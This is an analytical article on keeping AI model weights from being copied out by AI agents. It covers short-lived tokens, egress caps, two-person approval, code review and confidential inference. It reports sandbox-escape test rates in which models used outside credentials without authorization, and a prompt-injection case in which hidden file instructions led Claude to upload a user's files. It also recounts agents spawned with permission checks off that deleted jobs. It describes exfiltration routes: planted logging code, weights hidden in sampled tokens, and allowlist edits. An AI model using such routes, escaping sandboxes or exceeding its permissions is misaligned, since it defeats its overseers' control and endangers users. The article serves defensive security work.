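The job queue is a less obvious way around the denial. Suppose another task allows the agent to submit jobs, and those jobs run under a service account that can read checkpoints. The agent could submit a job that copies a checkpoint to an ordinary folder, without contacting the store itself. To prevent this, jobs have to run with the submitter's limits, including the denial. A narrow weight interface could still run the mathematics test for the agent, because it reads the weights under its own identity.

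### Fifteen minutes is enough to copy a model

A short lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. The thieves who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025 used stolen session tokens to help them do it, and a token that expires in minutes gives a thief much less time. Expiry helps far less against an agent that already has a valid token and a fast connection.

At 10 gigabits per second, a connection carries 1.25 gigabytes per second. A 15-minute token lasts 900 seconds, so the agent can copy

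1.25 × 900 = 1,125 gigabytes,

or about 1.1 terabytes. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up one terabyte, so the agent could copy all of it with more than a minute to spare. At 100 gigabits per second, it would need only 80 seconds.

Shortening token lifetimes doesn't solve this. At the slower speed, a token would have to expire after eight seconds to keep the loss below 10 gigabytes, or 1 percent of that model, and eight seconds is impractical for most work. Capping the connection at about 11 megabytes per second would keep the loss below 10 gigabytes with a 15-minute token. Some storage services also check the token only when a download starts, so a large copy can continue after the token expires.

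Automatic renewal weakens the limit further. An agent that works for eight hours needs 32 such tokens in a row, and nobody wants to approve each one. If the broker renews them unconditionally, the agent effectively has an eight-hour token and could copy 36 terabytes. Renewal adds protection only if the broker sometimes refuses it, so before each renewal the broker should check that the task is still open, that the user still has the necessary rights and that no monitor has flagged the agent. Even then, a flagged agent keeps its access until the current token expires, unless the storage system also checks a list of revoked tokens.

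The Frontier Model Forum considers it promising to grant permissions only when a task needs them and revoke them immediately afterward, but notes that this makes agents less useful for recurring work. For example, the agent that restarts failed training jobs overnight needs standing access, but the company can limit that access to requesting restarts from the training system. The training system would load the checkpoint, so the agent would never need permission to read it.

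### The token issuer as a single point of failure

When a company moves credentials out of thousands of sandboxes, it concentrates them in one place. Anyone who takes over the vault has every credential in it. Anyone who steals the broker's signing key can create valid tokens for any identity the broker serves, including those of people who handle model weights.

An outage would do less damage but is more likely. Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at once in August. If that many agents each renewed a token every 15 minutes, the broker would receive about 33 requests per second. That is a light load, but if the broker failed, all the agents would lose access within 15 minutes. Engineers would then be tempted to issue longer-lived tokens or let services accept expired ones, and an attacker could cause an outage to get them to do so.

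The proxy can fail too. Anthropic found that standard isolation software held up well across its products, while the parts it had built itself had flaws. In one case, a malicious file in a Claude Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's own key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, and Cowork needs access to Anthropic's service to run. Anthropic fixed this with a new proxy that passes requests to its service only if they carry the session's own token. Limiting the tokens a company issues doesn't stop an outsider from giving an agent a different credential, so the proxy has to check whose credential each request carries.

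A company can protect the weights from a failure of the research issuer by giving the weight-handling environment its own issuer. The checkpoint store would then reject all tokens signed by the research issuer. This is stronger than the explicit denial, because neither a mistake in the research policies nor a stolen research signing key could open the store. Agents should have no write access to the second issuer's code or policies, and changes to either should need a second person's approval. NemoClaw puts policy, storage and the proxy into one gateway, which is convenient for an operator with a few agents but too concentrated for this purpose.

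### How often models use what lies outside the sandbox

Issuing limited tokens only helps if the agent keeps to the credentials it was given. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of whether its models do this. Siren gives a model routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task.

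*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews, adds details about Siren's design. Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes, ranging from simple process isolation to full virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may stress urgency or encourage the model to search, but it contains no instruction to leave the sandbox and no permission to use anything outside it. A hardened outer sandbox protects real systems. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

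Anthropic separately measures how often a model reaches outside or tries to, how often it uses something there, and how often it does so without reasonable authorization. According to 杨, the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 reached outside or tried to in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios, but only 0.6 to 1.6 percent ended in unauthorized use. The rate of unauthorized use was 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5.

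Anthropic had already published results from a weakened sandbox when it released Mythos 5.2 on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. These figures are higher than the rates of unauthorized use but, for the newer models, far below the rates of reaching outside, so they probably count all actual use, whether or not the model had reasonable grounds for it.

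Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better, though its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped. The models may also do better because they recognize the test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) points out that in 43 percent of transcripts from another Anthropic audit, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behavior.

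The objection is fair, but models recognizing the test probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. In the same audit, Mythos 5.1 recognized that it was being tested 35 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 did 36 percent of the time, yet Mythos 5.1 was at least seven times as likely to use outside resources without authorization in Siren. This comparison assumes that models recognize Siren about as often as they recognize the audit, which may be wrong.

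杨 reports that attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68 to 96 percent when Anthropic's system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting sandbox flaws and an automatic check of each command before it ran. With all three measures, unauthorized use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 percent in Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that these results don't show how likely such behavior is in real use and that the measures don't replace a properly configured sandbox.

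The rates apply only when a flaw and a useful credential are both present, and Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting. But real sandboxes also have flaws. Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. At a rate of 3.1 percent, if a flaw exposed a helpful credential to 1,000 agents, about 31 would use it, and a company can lose a model if just one copy of its weights gets out. A company should therefore keep credentials for weight storage out of agents' sandboxes and off the machines that host them.

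## Anthropic's two-person approval and limits on outbound data

Even if no agent holds a credential for the weights, some employees still need access to them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 alongside Claude Opus 4, describes how the company controls that access. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its safeguards for models that might help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed it. The company added more than 100 security controls, including requiring a second person to approve access to weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

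### How an employee gets access

Anthropic's approval system works in five steps:

1. An employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason.
3. A second person authorizes the request when it comes in, not in advance.
4. The system grants access for a limited period.
5. The permission expires automatically.

A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't open the weights with that account alone. The security team also has fewer accesses to watch, and can compare the stated reason for each with what the employee did.

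In October 2024 plans kept on its policy's history page, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to end persistent, high-privilege access to weights and grant only the permissions each job required. It also planned research tools that work without direct access to weights, much like RAND's narrow interfaces. The 2025 report describes the approval system but not the tools, so outsiders can't tell how often staff still need direct access.

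The approval still depends on the second person reading the request carefully. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a weakness in a similar check. Claude Code usually shows employees any command they have not already allowed, but their review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly everything they check is harmless. Requests for weights are presumably much rarer than commands, which should make careful review easier. Even so, approvals by several people have failed to prevent some very large cryptocurrency thefts.

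### An agent in the approved session

The physical key should prevent an agent from requesting access alone, at least if the key requires a touch. It does less once a person has obtained access. Suppose an employee gets two hours of access to find out why a checkpoint won't load, and has a coding agent running at the same time. Whether the agent can read the checkpoint depends on what the system attaches the permission to:

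- If the permission belongs to the employee's account, every program running under that account can use it, including agents working on unrelated tasks.
- If it belongs to one login session on one machine, only agents in that session can use it.
- If it covers a single operation, such as copying a named checkpoint to a named server, an agent has little to inherit.

Anthropic's published descriptions of the control don't settle which of these applies. Anthropic redacted a footnote to the two-person rule in the February report on grounds of public safety, and in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview to protect intellectual property. The April document comes closest to an answer, adding that the model is "occasionally granted relatively sensitive internal access", which raises the risk of exposing sensitive data. It doesn't say whether that access has ever included weights.

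The question doesn't arise for every agent, because some have no employee's permission to inherit. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, describes agents, such as an autonomous code reviewer, that run under single-purpose service accounts with no human identity attached. But in its article on containing Claude, Anthropic says that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier.

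*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report by the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts an incident in which an agent ended up with more freedom than anyone intended. An employee gave the agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and old instructions caused it to start other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, and only the deletion alerted staff. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm it because it was monitoring neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents.

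Nothing in this account suggests that an agent copied weights. But copying a file causes no visible damage, so the same agents could have read a checkpoint without anyone noticing. Anthropic says new blocking controls would very likely have prevented the permission bypass. In August, Anthropic also extended its monitoring to most internal use of its strongest models as agents. At that time, it was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

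### The ten controls Anthropic lists in 2026

The February, April and August documents list the same ten controls for protecting weights. Anthropic designed them mainly to protect against outside thieves and unsophisticated insiders. The last column below gives an estimate of how well each would work against an agent running in an employee's session, based on how such controls normally operate.

| Control | What it does | Against an agent in an employee's session |
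|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow down transfers out of sensitive environments | Strong |
| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee's consent | Strong before access, unclear afterward |
| Allowlisting of programs | Lets only approved software run on employees' devices | Weak, because the agent is approved software |
| Hardware security keys | Prevent theft of logins through fake pages | Weak after the employee has logged in |
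| Device authorization | Admits only company-managed devices | Weak if the agent runs on one |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Keep weights from being written outside the security perimeter | Strong |
| Hourly re-authentication | Limits how long a stolen privileged login works | Partial |
| Network segmentation | Separates environments by sensitivity | Strong if the agent is outside the weight environment |
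| Central monitoring | Flags unusual activity | Partial, because an alert may come too late |
| Network source rules | Reject privileged requests from unapproved locations | Weak, because the agent is in an approved location |

Checking where a request comes from does little to stop the agent, because it already runs on an approved device and network. Limiting where data can be sent works much better. Hourly re-authentication, like short-lived tokens, is only a partial defense, because an agent with a fast connection could copy a whole model within the hour.

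In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get a key for Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. The key let them query the models, but they got no weights, so the separation between using a model and holding its weights worked in this real incident.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge the list as a whole because the August report redacts its caveats on six of the ten controls and does not identify the six. If the caveats cover the egress limits and the two-person rule, the protection against agents could be considerably weaker than the table suggests.

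The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but allows the specific measures to change. By the time AI systems can automate research, Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behavior by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". This identifies agents as insiders more clearly than anything in the 2025 report.

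For the same stage, the policy recommends that the whole industry reach security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Anthropic does not promise to reach that level alone. Its own plan calls for ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that Anthropic's weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3" while its models have become much stronger. The criticism is reasonable given how much more access agents have now than in May 2025, although Anthropic could have improved individual controls without changing the public list.

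### Agent-written code that runs beside the weights

An agent that can't read the weights may still write code that can. Suppose an agent is improving the program that loads checkpoints onto inference servers, and adds a diagnostic log that records some of the weights. Reviewers approve the change because it looks like an ordinary debugging aid. The program runs under its own service account, which has permission to read weights, and sends its log to a research system that the agent can read. Nobody has requested access to the weights, so the two-person approval is never triggered.

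Anthropic's defense at this point is its control over code changes. For repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, makes designated teams responsible for critical parts, and accepts only cryptographically signed commits (saved sets of code changes). It also verifies signatures when it builds software, which makes it harder for someone to insert code after the review.

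A signature shows which key signed a change and that nobody has altered it since, but not who wrote the code. If an agent works in a session where an employee's signing key is available, its commits carry the employee's signature. A company can fix this by giving each agent its own signing key and refusing to build any program for the weight-handling environment unless a person has also signed the change with a key that requires a touch.

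Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to check minor updates to changes that reviewers have already approved. This saves a lot of time, but an agent could exploit it by submitting a harmless loader, waiting for a person to approve it and then adding the log as a small correction. Anthropic does not publish how it decides which updates are minor. A safe rule would require a person to review every change to code that handles weights, however small.

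By early 2026, the process included more checks. The February and April documents state that people review code before it enters shared codebases. A Claude model also looks for security flaws and for differences between a change's stated purpose and its actual effects, so it has a fair chance of catching the diagnostic log, which has little to do with loading weights faster. Automatic tests check fixed security rules, such as that two machines can't exchange network traffic, but they would miss a log sent over a permitted connection.

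Anthropic says that staff merge research code into the main codebase less consistently, so less of it passes through these checks. This is a weakness because new ways of using checkpoints first appear in research code.

The reviewing model has usually been weaker than the best model writing code. It was Opus 4.5 in February, when Opus 4.6 was available, and Opus 4.6 in April, when staff had Mythos Preview. According to thezvi, it was Opus 4.8 in August, when Anthropic was already using an internal model stronger than Mythos 5. A different model is less likely to cooperate with the model that wrote the code or share its blind spots, but a weaker one may not understand a clever change.

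Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merges into its production codebases, and thezvi reads the August report as implying that humans no longer do most internal code reviews. If so, one model is often checking another's code, except where Anthropic requires human review.

Monitoring offers some help after the fact. In February, Anthropic had a supervising model check at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands that Claude Code produced for more than 90 percent of employees. In a test on 187 synthetic examples of subtle attacks, it caught 91 percent. In real use, it flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. That may be enough to find an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but it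 is not enough for weight theft. Anthropic acknowledges in its April assessment that such monitoring is unsuitable for unrecoverable actions.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Egress limits are useful because they still work when other controls have failed. Whether an agent has inherited a permission or planted code in a loader, the weights have to travel out over some connection. If a model takes up S bytes and the connection carries r bits per second, copying it takes

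t = 8S / r seconds,

because a byte has eight bits. For a model of 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes, this gives:

| Speed limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

In 2025, Anthropic called its controls on outbound data preliminary. It hoped eventually to set limits so low that a thief who had taken over much of the company's systems would still find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. It has not published the limits. Anthropic reported that setting up the controls had an immediate benefit because it had to learn what data was leaving and why. It also regards the limits as preparation for networks with no outside connections, in case they become necessary.

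The right limit depends on how quickly the company can detect and stop a theft. If that takes T seconds and the model is S bytes, the limit has to stay below 8S / T bits per second. Anthropic's guide for security chiefs cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organizations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident. A company that took that long to stop the theft of a 2-terabyte model would need a limit below about 2.8 megabits per second.

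Compression makes this harder. A thief who can run code beside the weights can store each number less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The copy loses some quality but shrinks to 500 gigabytes. At 1 megabit per second, 724 gigabytes can leave in 67 days, which is more than enough for the whole copy. The company would have to reduce the limit to about 0.7 megabits per second or, better, detect the theft much sooner.

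Like RAND's limits on queries, the cap has to cover the whole environment. If each of 100 servers may send 1 megabit per second, together they can send the full 2 terabytes in less than two days.

A company opening a new data center can't wait 185 days for the weights to arrive, so it needs a faster route for approved transfers. Anyone who can use that route, or change the list of approved destinations, can get around the limit. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said it was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways to bypass them. Each exception to an egress limit should need separate approval by two people and apply to one file, one destination and a fixed amount of data.

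### Hiding weights in a model's answers

A company can't block the answers its model sends to users. If a million users each receive 50 tokens per second at four bytes per token, 1.6 gigabits leave every second, enough to send a 2-terabyte file in under three hours. A low cap on all outbound traffic would shut the service down, so answers need a separate exit that passes only text.

Weights can also be smuggled out in a model's text output. A model usually picks each token partly at random from several plausible ones. Someone who controls the software on an inference server can replace the random choice with one that encodes a piece of the weights. The answer still reads normally, but an accomplice who receives it can decode the hidden data. Code written by an agent can introduce such a change to the server.

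Hiding stolen data in a model's answers is slow if the thief has few accounts. If 1,000 accounts each receive 50 tokens per second, with one hidden bit per token, the thief gets 50,000 bits per second. Stealing 2 terabytes at that rate takes about ten years. With 100,000 accounts, it takes 37 days. The thief could go faster by sending raw data instead of plausible text, but even a simple filter should detect the gibberish.

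The company can check for hidden data by rerunning some requests on a separate, trusted machine. With the same model, input and random numbers, that machine should produce nearly the same answer. Small rounding differences between chips sometimes change a token even when nobody has interfered, so the check must tolerate a few mismatches. A careful thief can hide data only within that tolerance. If this leaves 1 percent of the original capacity, the 37-day theft would again take about ten years.

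If the company reruns a random 1 percent of answers on the trusted machine, it has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300 altered answers, provided the thief's tampering is large enough for the check to recognize. The trusted machine must run separately reviewed code, because if the same tampered program runs on both machines, it may make the same substitutions on each, and the answers will match.

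### The dispute over Anthropic's own standard

Under ASL-3, Anthropic has to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers covered by the standard include corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees, but not sophisticated insiders. According to the policy's history, Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

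The policy defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Taken literally, this includes every employee who can use the two-person approval system, no matter how little they know about hacking. An agent running in such an employee's session would presumably also fall under the exclusion for sophisticated insiders. The controls still apply to that agent, but Anthropic does not claim they are strong enough to stop it.

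The exclusion became central to a public argument about whether Anthropic meets its own standard. A critic outside the company pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in their data centers. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, its staff could get almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights. The critic believed that a competent team could then extract the weights, and concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to withstand corporate espionage. The critic thought an attempt was unlikely, with about a 6 percent chance within a year, and was mainly concerned with whether the policy's commitments meant anything.

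One Anthropic staff member said that the company applies ASL-3 in every cloud environment. But another said that the scenario was out of scope because people at a cloud provider can count as insiders. The critic objected that most readers take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and that the broader reading could exclude thousands of people from the standard.

The second staff member then clarified that sophisticated insiders were meant to be people with authorized access to the weights, and was unsure why the policy referred to access to systems that process them. On this reading, a data center worker who can touch the machine but is not authorized to use the weights is in scope. The staff member's impression was that Anthropic is highly protected against such workers, though this was not their decision to make. Another participant argued that modern cloud hardware prevents the provider's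 staff from reading customers' data, even if they can enter the building. The critic replied that attackers with physical access have a long record of defeating such protections.

The critic was right about the wording, since even an Anthropic employee read the definition differently from what it says. It is much less clear whether a provider could extract the weights, because neither side could show how Anthropic's partners protect the machines in question. Under the 2025 report, partners must have equivalent controls, including access approvals and code review by several people, but the report gives no results from testing them. By August 2026, ai.rud.is reports, Anthropic was warning that weight theft becomes harder to prevent as it adds computing from providers with uneven security.

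Anthropic had not resolved the ambiguity by 2026. One appendix of its February report excludes sophisticated insiders and anyone with persistent access to systems that process weights, while another also excludes people who can request temporary access. The April assessment repeats the broader exclusion. The difference matters for agents because most employees who work with weights should have only temporary access. If Anthropic adopted the narrower exclusion, which would cover those employees, it would also have to show that an agent can't misuse a permission its user has just obtained.

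## Confidential inference: releasing decryption keys to verified machines

An employee who receives approval under Anthropic's two-person process can read the weights, and an agent in the same session may be able to as well. A company can avoid this by storing its weights only in encrypted form and giving the decryption key to a machine instead of a person, after verifying which software the machine is running.

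Anthropic published such a design in June 2025 with Pattern Labs, an AI security company now called Irregular. Their joint paper, *Confidential Inference Systems*, sets out general principles. A shorter Anthropic post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, sketches the version Anthropic was building for its own servers. Both are about inference, the running of finished models. Anthropic called the work early research and did not commit to deploying it.

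Companies already encrypt stored files and network traffic, but a model's weights have to be decrypted for the model to run, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large models. Confidential computing protects the weights while they are decrypted. The processor sets aside protected memory that neither the operating system nor other programs on the machine can read. It also switches off debugging tools that would reveal what is happening inside.

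### From an encrypted file to a running model

The design releases the key in six steps:

1. The company encrypts the finished weights and puts them in ordinary storage. A separate key service holds the decryption key.
2. A server starts up. Before each piece of software runs, the hardware records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the software changes.
3. A small program called the loader starts in protected memory and creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the loader's private key can decrypt it.
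4. The hardware signs an attestation, a report that contains the fingerprints and the loader's public key.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with its list of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the decryption key with the loader's public key and sends it.
6. The loader recovers the decryption key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the AI chips.

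The hardware usually combines the fingerprints into a single value. If r is the current value and s is the next piece of software, the new value is

r′ = H(r ‖ H(s)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. Software can add to this value but can't set it, so a machine that has started an unapproved program can't return to the approved value without restarting.

The attestation includes the loader's public key so that only that loader can decrypt the key service's reply. An agent that controls part of the network could forward a genuine server's attestation to the key service and intercept the reply, but it couldn't decrypt it. An old attestation wouldn't help either, because the loader's private key disappears when the server shuts down.

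In Anthropic's version, the loader runs in its own virtual machine. Most of the inference software stays outside it, where engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it.

### What a storage permission is worth

In the earlier example, the researcher's agent copies an unreleased model and uploads it to an outsider. If the store holds only encrypted files, the outsider gets terabytes of unreadable data. Anyone who steals a token can use it unless the system ties it to one machine. But an attestation describes the machine requesting the key, so the agent can't get the key from its sandbox, which can't produce the loader's fingerprint.

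Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore consider it acceptable to keep the encrypted files in less secure storage, such as an ordinary cloud bucket. They still count theft of these files as a risk, because a thief can keep them until someone breaches the key service or breaks the encryption. Limits on copying remain useful for this reason, but a misconfigured storage role no longer exposes the model.

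The method also suits agents that restart failed inference servers, because the agent needs permission only to start a server, which then gets the key itself.

This protects only the copies that the company encrypts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup can defeat the whole system, and that weights exist in readable form before encryption if training takes place outside protected hardware. They suggest destroying the readable copies once the encrypted ones are ready. That is feasible for a finished model on inference servers but much harder for a checkpoint store that researchers use every week, because every tool that opens a checkpoint would have to run in protected memory.

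### Who can still get the weights

The people who control the key service and the approved software can still get the weights. The following table draws mainly on the risks that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

| Right | How its holder could get readable weights |
|---|---|
| Editing the key service's policy | Approve a program that writes the decrypted weights to a file |
| Choosing who can edit the policy | Add themselves, then edit it |
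| Running the key service or its cloud account | Bypass the policy and use the key |
| Building or signing the loader | Hide a leak in approved software |
| Signing programs for the loader to run | Approve one that returns weights as its output |
| Removing old versions from the approved list | Leave a flawed loader approved and exploit it |
| Handling the weights before encryption | Copy them |

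In the paper's example, a company keeps its encrypted weights and its key service with Amazon. Someone who takes over the company's administrator account can find the files and the key, then use "a simple policy edit" to give themselves permission to decrypt. The attacker doesn't have to defeat any protected hardware.

The company can instead run the key service on its own machine. This removes the risk posed by the cloud account, but the company must then build a secure key service and get the attestation checks right. It can also run the service inside the protected hardware, as RAND's two highest levels effectively require, so that the key never leaves. This is difficult because some protected environments have no permanent storage for a key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

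Attackers with physical access to a server can also defeat this kind of protection. In 2025, researchers did so on Intel and AMD processors by attaching devices to servers' memory connections, and both companies replied that their products weren't designed to stop such attacks. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* argues that the technology is still worthwhile for most users, because an attacker who could once read memory by taking over the host's software now has to do something much harder. This argument is more reassuring about agents than about cloud providers, since an agent can't attach a device to a server.

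Anthropic's 2025 version had a larger gap on this side because methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. Anthropic would therefore rely on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. This version would do little to settle the dispute over whether a provider's staff could take Claude's weights.

### Whether agents hold any of these rights

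Neither 2025 publication mentions AI agents as possible holders of these rights, and Anthropic has not said publicly whether any of its agents can edit the key service's policy or sign builds. But an agent could easily acquire such a right by accident, because routine maintenance involves using it.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why new inference servers won't start. The logs show that the key service is refusing to give them decryption keys because an update changed the loader's fingerprint. The correct repair is to add the new fingerprint to the approved list. An agent that can edit the list can do this in a minute, but under prompt injection it could use the same permission to approve a program that copies the weights.

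Requiring a second person's approval gives limited protection. The reviewer sees one fingerprint, a long string of letters and digits, replace another, and can't tell from it what the program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program. The reviewer can then build the loader independently and check that the fingerprint matches. Someone still has to read the source code, and the build tools must be free of tampering. The paper cites a 2016 security talk about tools for building protected programs. The tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

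The company can avoid frequent edits by approving everything that carries the build server's signature instead of listing fingerprints, but this makes the build server as sensitive as the key. An agent that could change the build server's settings, or approve code in an employee's session, could get its own program signed. A short, general loader is a better way to reduce edits. The same loader can serve many models and should rarely need to change, so people have time to review each change thoroughly.

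Agents can still help with this work if they only propose changes. No agent should be able to use the signing key, change the key service's policy, or change who can edit it, and two people should confirm each change with a physical touch. The same rules apply to a separate token issuer for the weight-handling environment.

Anthropic is also exploring key services that outside parties would run, each checking the approved software independently. An agent inside the company that took over the company's own key service still couldn't get a key that only the outside service holds. The company would depend on the outside party to keep its models online, which may explain why this is still only an idea.

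Approved software can also leak weights without anyone changing a list, through a flaw or through data hidden in a model's answers. Anthropic says it may limit outbound data at the loader. The loader would be a good place for a limit because it is small and agents have less opportunity to interfere with it than with the surrounding servers.

### How much the protection slows inference

A company is unlikely to adopt the method if it makes models much slower. As of June 2026, most public measurements of the slowdown covered only single GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) of NVIDIA's older Hopper generation, according to *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* by Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, which runs all its models on protected hardware. One such study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), found that a protected Hopper GPU produced 4 to 8 percent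 less output, with smaller losses when it handled more requests at once.

The most detailed figures for the newer Blackwell generation come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same work on the same server with the protection on and off:

| Workload | GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Inference with standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
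| Inference with adapted software | 1 | Under 1% |
| Inference on a large model | 4 | About 1.5% |
| The same model | 8 | About 3% |
| The same model with short answers | 8 | About 14% |
| Training | 8 | 10–13% |

The calculations themselves run at almost full speed. The delays arise when data or commands cross between chips, because the hardware has to encrypt them. Sending one command to a GPU took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on, compared with 3.45 without it. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added

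185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Output fell by a third. Software can avoid most of this by recording the whole series of commands and sending it as one. In a simplified test, this cut the added time per step from 141 percent to 4 percent.

The large loss the table shows for standard software has a related cause. The protection makes the GPU wait while each new piece of text travels back to the processor, whereas an unprotected GPU continues with the next step. The loss almost disappeared when Asad and Grunseid moved the transfer to a background process. With several GPUs, a small loss remains because they constantly exchange encrypted data.

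The choice of software therefore greatly affects how many GPUs a company needs. A company that needs 10,000 unprotected GPUs to serve its users would need about 300 more at a 3 percent loss, but about 5,400 more at a 35 percent loss.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they also published their bad results and explained how to reproduce both the good and the bad. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA similarly reports that protected systems reach 98 percent of normal performance. Neither figure measures how well the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection was secure and measured only the slowdown.

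The protection also disables detailed timing and profiling on the GPU, because these tools could reveal what is in memory. Engineers and agents who want to make a model run faster have to use coarser measurements or test a less valuable model on an unprotected machine.

### Training is harder to protect

Anthropic and Pattern Labs left training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings out of their design. The hardware can run training, as the table shows, and the slowdown has become more reasonable. An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that protected training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average as unprotected training. Even after the team tuned the software, training one language model took about three times as long. The team split the work between GPUs differently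 from Asad and Grunseid, so better chips don't explain all of the drop in overhead to 10–13 percent.

The newer result comes from a single server with eight GPUs, whereas companies train their largest models on many servers at once. If the same loss applied there, a 90-day run would take about 100 days. The loss may well be larger, because with the protection on, the hardware stops GPUs from sending data straight to the network, as they normally can. The data has to pass through the processors at both ends over a slower encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this slowdown.

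Newer systems extend the protection to more chips. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 protects 72 GPUs and the links between them as one unit. This should help with models that fit in one rack, but a large training run still has to send data between racks.

For research, the list of approved software is a bigger problem than speed. A researcher may change an experiment dozens of times a day, and each change gives the program a new fingerprint. The company could approve a general programming tool that runs whatever code the researcher types, but then an agent with access to the tool could use it to print the weights, even though the attestation would be accurate. Even on protected machines, research on readable weights therefore still needs separate environments and limits on what can leave them.

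### Who had announced its use by late 2026

Most of the announced uses protect a model or its users from the company that owns the machines. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), NVIDIA launched a version of its confidential computing in October for developers of leading AI models who rent whole servers from other companies. Cloud companies including CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure support NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA reports that Dell and the AI company SpaceXAI use it to protect model weights on customers' own premises, and that the speech company Deepgram does so with the security firm Fortanix.

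These uses give less protection against a developer's own agents. In NVIDIA's new version, the developer operates and verifies the environment, so the server's owner can't read the weights. But the developer's staff still decide which software runs. If an agent has inherited the rights of one of those staff members, the hardware will accept its choices as the developer's.

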